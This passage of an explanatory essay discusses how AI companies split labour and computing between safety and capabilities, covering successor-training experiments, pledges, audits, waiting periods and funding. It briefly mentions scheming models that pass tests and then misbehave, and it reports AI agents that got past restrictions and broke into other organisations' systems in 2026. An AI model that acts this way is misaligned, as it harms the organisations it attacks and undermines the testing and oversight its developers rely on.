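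All this depends heavily on experienced people. Greenblatt expects that testing whether people can defer to an AI system will be "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months, because the testing takes a lot of human judgement and AI can't replace that judgement until people can defer to it. He thinks it would be much easier with a few years. Extra researchers could therefore make a large difference, especially if they have designed and tried out the tests beforehand. They would help less by adding to evidence that already depends on one doubtful theory.

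### What would show whether the basin exists

One successful step, such as Claude Sonnet 5's improvement of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, wouldn't be enough evidence of a basin. Researchers would have to follow a series of systems and measure qualities that the systems weren't directly working to improve.

They could set up several chains of small models, in which each model helps to train and test the next, in a subject where experts know the answers. Some chains would start with good judgement and others with planted faults, and the experts would hide their final tests from all the models. If the chains that started above a certain standard improved over five or six generations while the others got worse, that would be good evidence of a basin with an edge. If even the best chains slowly got worse, Greenblatt's hope would look much less likely to come true.

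The researchers would also need to vary how much computing power each chain used to keep its successors trustworthy. If a chain improved only when it used ten times as much for this as for capabilities, that would show that a basin can exist and still be useless to a company with a one-month lead.

These experiments couldn't answer the question for systems far more capable than people. Experts couldn't grade the last models in such a chain, and a scheming model might behave well until the tests ended. But a company could learn whether the first few handovers make things better or worse, and it has to get through those before it faces the later ones. If it can't get even small models to improve their successors' judgement in a subject with known answers, it has little reason to expect success when the answers are unknown.

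## How much labour and computing goes to safety, and who decides

Cotra's main worry about the companies' plan is that they will put too little of their AI labour into safety, perhaps the equivalent of 100 people out of 100,000, or 0.1%. She told 80,000 Hours that she thinks the plan is more likely to fail for this reason than because alignment proves too hard. A 10% share would give safety the equivalent of 10,000 people.

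Suppose the same company has 100 human safety researchers and hires another 50. That would be a big expansion for a safety team, but it adds only as much labour as raising the AI share from 0.1% to 0.15%.

Progress grows more slowly than labour, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. If progress grew only with the square root of labour, raising safety's share of labour from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase, would still make safety research ten times as fast. Enlarging a team by half would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

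### Forecasts and published figures

In a written discussion in December 2022, Christiano predicted that companies would put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, expected 1–5% and thought it would be hard to tell alignment spending from public relations spending.

Anthropic has since estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as examples of the work counted as safety.

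The 6% is near the bottom of Christiano's range and just above Alfour's, but it is a share of research computing only and excludes the chips that serve customers. If research took two-thirds of a company's computing, the 6% would be 4% of the total, within Alfour's range. Christiano could reply that his higher figures were for a time when the risks looked severe, and that companies may not think that time has come.

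The 6% is also 60 times the share in Cotra's example, but her example is about AI workers at a company that has automated its research. In July, AI-driven research took only about 12% of Anthropic's research computing, so the 6% doesn't show what work AI workers will be assigned when there are many more of them. It also covers a single week, and Anthropic expects such numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

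OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and growth picked up after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires and researchers who moved from other work.

This is encouraging, but a count of human weeks could hide the problem Cotra is worried about. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, while one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Imagine 100 safety researchers at the median and 100 capabilities researchers at the 90th percentile. Half the people would work on safety, but they would have only

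2,400 / (2,400 + 23,000) ≈ 9%

of the AI labour. OpenAI's summary doesn't break the spending down in this way, so the real split could be better or worse.

### What became of earlier promises

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which was to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that the team never came close to getting that much, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two heads had resigned.

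The promise was also vague. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. The promise covered only computing the company already had, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips, even if the team had received everything promised.

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company is least likely to have such a lead in a close race, which is also when it will be most tempted to cut corners.

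Both companies paused some work in August and September 2026, after their AI agents got past restrictions and broke into other organisations' systems. By its own account, OpenAI stopped some of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over concerns raised by its own researchers.

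Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It kept releasing models in the meantime, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

The pauses show that leaders will sometimes accept a delay when a system has visibly misbehaved. They are weaker evidence that leaders would accept one for a model that looks fine but might be scheming, because there would be no break-in to cite as a reason.

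### The position in December 2026

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic was doing some of this alone. It has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying that no specific incident prompted the decision. He still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

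Anthropic is also moving staff to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Of everything Anthropic announced, this comes closest to the redirection Cotra wants. But the projects include security, monitoring and safeguards as well as alignment, so perhaps only a minority of these people will do alignment research. Security is still a good use of them, since someone who steals a model won't be bound by its developer's precautions.

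Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei describes the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blogger at Tech Trenches doubts that anyone could tell if the delay were real. The post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's products also kept to schedule, with two updated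 models released on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A chief executive who wants to raise the share of labour that goes to safety from 6% to 50% will have to explain the lost revenue to investors, even though they don't set that share.

### A schedule for a responsible developer

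Clymer has written a plan for an imaginary AI developer that takes the risks seriously. The developer advances capabilities as fast as it can until AI is meaningfully speeding up its research. Until then, it puts most of its safety effort into preparation, which means warning people about the risks, building very strong security and getting ready to have AI do safety research. It goes fast at first because a developer that falls behind will have weaker AI workers later and no lead to use for safety work.

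The following invented numbers show how a developer might carry out such a plan. Labour is measured in human equivalents and includes both people and AI.

| Stage | Length | Research labour | Share for safety | Safety labour | Years of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a little | 1 year | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 200 |
| AI doubles the pace of research | 1 year | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
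| AI does most of the research | 6 months | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| AI does nearly all of it | 6 months | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The developer does about 47,000 years of safety work in total, about 85% of it in the last six months. If its leaders lost their nerve at that point and put only 10% of the labour into safety, the total would drop to about 12,000 years, leaving three-quarters of the work undone even if they had kept their word for the previous two and a half years.

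Any plan to go fast now and switch to safety later has a serious weakness, because it requires the biggest sacrifice at the end, when competition is strongest and each week of AI labour is worth the most. Even in 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team couldn't get the fifth of the company's computing it had been promised, which would have cost far less then than it would now.

The intermediate steps make the plan more believable because outsiders can check whether the developer is keeping to it before the last stage. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled would put the company in the second row, where the target is 20%. Its 6% in July was well below that. The comparison is loose, since 6% is a share of computing, and many safety experiments need fewer chips than capabilities experiments do. But if the share were still 6% when AI did most of the research, a sudden jump to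 80% would be hard to believe.

### Why a required share is hard to enforce

A government could require companies to use half their computing for safety. Cotra first asks what would count as safety research under such a law. A method that makes coding agents more honest about their mistakes is alignment work, but it also makes them easier to sell.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count computing as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Suppose a company reports that 10% of its computing goes to safety, but computing that makes up 6% of its total also improves its products. Under this definition, only 4% counts as safety work. This removes the easiest way to cheat, but it would discourage a company from doing useful alignment research if it were close to a limit on capabilities work.

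Cotra imagines auditors checking how labour is used by asking each team leader what they are working on. She thinks this would take regulators with much deeper technical knowledge than governments have now. She also suspects that red tape will keep governments from adopting AI as fast as the companies they regulate.

Dean and Larsen describe how an audit might work. A company would log every computing job, including who started it, which chips it ran on, and what code and data it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities work. These would be picked at random, with each project's chance proportional to the computing it used. An outside auditor would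 check all this.

Random picks are a good way to catch large-scale cheating. If a tenth of the computing labelled as safety were really capabilities work, the chance that at least one of 30 picks would land on it is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise that the project was mislabelled, which is harder if the company has described it cleverly.

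Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is strong enough against a company determined to cheat, for instance by running work on unreported chips. They think extra measures could limit the auditors' error to about 6%. That would be enough to confirm that a company had cut capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20%, as in their example, but it would be much less useful for checking a safety share of only 6%.

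Their example also illustrates why a slowdown doesn't by itself bring more safety research. When their imaginary company cuts its capabilities research, most of the computing this frees goes to serving customers, which rises from about 19% of the company's computing to 51%. This may be a sensible compromise, because it makes slowing down affordable. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

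### Agreements between rivals

A company that alone raises the share of its resources going to safety may fall behind its competitors, so companies would find it easier to raise their shares together. Wiblin suggested a contract under which each company would spend 50% of its computing on safety and none would lose its position. Cotra expected this to run into big problems with antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less.

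The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that Amodei thinks the American government would have to issue a narrow waiver before companies could discuss slowing down together. Somebody has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and how quickly they improve. Six companies agreed in the White House Accord, signed in September 2026, to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the newsletter suggests that the accord might serve as the waiver. But the accord is voluntary, and a court might not accept it as a waiver. A law that directly set the share that goes to safety would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with each other.

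Amodei prefers rules that set waiting periods. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Alignment and security work are exempt. He wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period works rather like a required share. For two weeks, the newest model is available for safety research but not for capabilities research. If a company trained such a model every 90 days, safety teams would have exclusive use of it about 16% of the time under the 14-day rule, and at least two-thirds of the time under the proposed law. An auditor could check this more easily than a percentage, because any capabilities job on the new model during the wait would be a violation. But the previous model could continue capabilities research in the meantime, and the wait does little good if safety teams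 have too few chips or people to use the new model. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies compare their models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. A METR employee quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks this is better than limiting computing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. Zvi notes that perplexity misses everything a model learns after the first stage of training. A limit on perplexity could help slow the growth of capabilities, but a company could stay within it and do no safety research.

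Employees may currently have more power than regulators over how much labour and computing goes to safety. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes a coalition of machine-learning researchers who would refuse to work for companies that cross agreed red lines. Companies can't easily replace these researchers now, but the researchers will lose most of their leverage once AI can do their jobs. A coalition that wanted companies to commit a binding share of their resources to safety would therefore have to demand it before crunch time was far along.

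### What outside funders could do

Foundations could buy AI labour themselves and give it to independent researchers, without waiting for companies to devote a larger share of their resources to safety. Cotra suggests that a funder separately track what it spends on AI for its grantees, and check whether that share of its spending is rising as fast as AI is improving. It should also keep testing which kinds of research AI can do. If AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, for example, she would consider shifting grants towards more mathematical safety work.

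Using as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, for 250 days a year, would cost $600,000 a year at list prices. With $100 million, a foundation could pay for a year of AI use at that level for about 167 researchers, or for only 17 at the 90th percentile. Forethought thinks that groups hoping to automate strategic and philosophical research should be ready to spend well over $100 million on running AI. Few funders can spend that much, and no foundation could match a leading company that moved a few per cent of its own computing to safety.

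Outside money could still pay for work that companies have little reason to do well, such as trying to discredit their own safety cases. It would also allow researchers who don't depend on a company's approval to repeat its experiments.

The price of computing could rise steeply in crunch time, because companies will want the chips to train their next models. Cotra suggests hedging by holding investments that gain value when computing gets more expensive. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and the price of computing triples. If it has kept everything in cash, it can buy only a third as much computing as before. If it has put half into shares that also triple, it has $2 billion and can buy two-thirds as much. The hedge could fail if chip companies' shares fell while rents for chips rose. It would also make the foundation richer when AI speeds up and poorer if governments slow it down, which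 is awkward for a funder that may want to argue for a slowdown.

A foundation could go further and buy chips, rent them out in ordinary times, and take them back for safety research in crunch time. It would then need a deal with an AI company to run the latest models on them. Forethought recommends getting early commitments from companies that rent out computing, and promises of priority access to future models from AI companies. Computing is still available outside the leading AI companies, which used less than half of the world's supply in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But OpenAI's and Anthropic's share may grow rapidly over the next few years.

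### What could stop them

Money won't help outsiders if companies don't sell their best models. Cotra expects outsiders to be able to buy good AI labour at the start of crunch time, because the leading companies will be within about a month of each other and will need the revenue. Later, one company might pull ahead and keep its best system to itself. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead can grow, because the leading company gets each speedup first.

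Outsiders could also lose access for good reasons. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models is a safety measure, but unless the company makes exceptions, the pause also keeps those models from independent safety researchers. The safer a company's release policy, the more important it is for funders to arrange researchers' access in advance.

Funders might also hesitate for too long. Wiblin imagined a foundation spending $10 billion on what looked like the start of an intelligence explosion, then having nothing left when it turned out to be a false alarm. Cotra thought this fear was plausible and that ordinary procedure would delay spending further. She thought the decision would be easier if AI had already automated most of a foundation's own work, because its staff would have seen what AI could do. She was more worried that AI would be excellent at technical safety research while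 still making horrible mistakes in grantmaking. The staff would then see little reason to hurry when they most needed to spend.
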